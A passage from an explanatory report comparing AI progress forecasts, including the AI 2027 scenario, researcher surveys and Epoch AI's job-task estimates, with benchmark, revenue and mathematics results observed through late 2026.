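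| Largest AI company's annualised revenue (AI 2027) | $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |

Todd explains two of the mistakes behind the slow forecasts. Progress had sped up in 2024, but many people expected it to fall back towards the older trend. Todd also hadn't fully appreciated how benchmark scores grow. At low scores, going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%, so an unimpressive result may be only a few such steps from a very high one.

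According to Todd, events have moved 70–90% as fast as in the AI 2027 scenario, while almost all other forecasters predicted slower progress than has occurred. This comparatively good record is some evidence for the scenario's general approach, but not for the individual gap estimates, because nobody has yet tested the milestone for vague goals.

The largest error was in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions worth a million dollars each, around 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them, with a computer-checked proof. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027, partly because new insights seemed much harder than problems with known answers, but that gap turned out to be small. A computer can check a formal proof,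 so the result suggests that needing new ideas holds AI back less when checking is reliable. Greenblatt's restriction to tasks that need no new ideas may therefore have been too cautious, although no proof can establish that a database suits its users.

Todd's list consists mostly of benchmark scores and revenue. Forecasts about wider effects turned out differently. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected little change in employment or economic growth by now, but some more ambitious predictions failed. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five forecasts by August and marked four as missed, including predictions that AI would write 90% of code and that agents would join the workforce in 2025. The sample is tiny, and the site picks the most prominent predictions. Some of the missed forecasts may only have been too early. Todd's rule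 of thumb is that what company leaders expect within six months takes six to 18 months.

Benchmarks have also made people too optimistic. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) discusses GDPval, for which OpenAI had hundreds of experts create realistic tasks from many occupations. GPT-5.2 soon matched the experts, but the economic effects remained small. The article compares benchmark design to searching under a streetlight, because designers choose tasks that are easy to score.

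Its author instead tried agents on three jobs from everyday work and estimated when they would succeed at the first attempt.

| Job | Chance by the end of 2026 | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild an interactive website for a complex economic model | 10% | Late 2027 |
| Write a publishable article from supplied data, with two rounds of comments | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Copy a finished article from Google Docs to two websites | 10% | Mid-2028 |

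The website job shows how a forecaster might adjust a benchmark trend. The author expected METR's 50% horizon to reach about a day by the end of 2026, and thought the job would take a person several days. The website also had to handle unstable calculations correctly, and many people would have to try it to find its less obvious bugs. Claude Code had produced a working page, but its predictions differed greatly from the original model's.

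METR's time horizon had reached about a work week by November, five times what the author expected. If length were the only obstacle, models would have had an even chance of success a year earlier than forecast. But in Hong's tests that month on other work by Epoch's staff, no model met the standard on any task, so the author was probably right to be cautious about the work.
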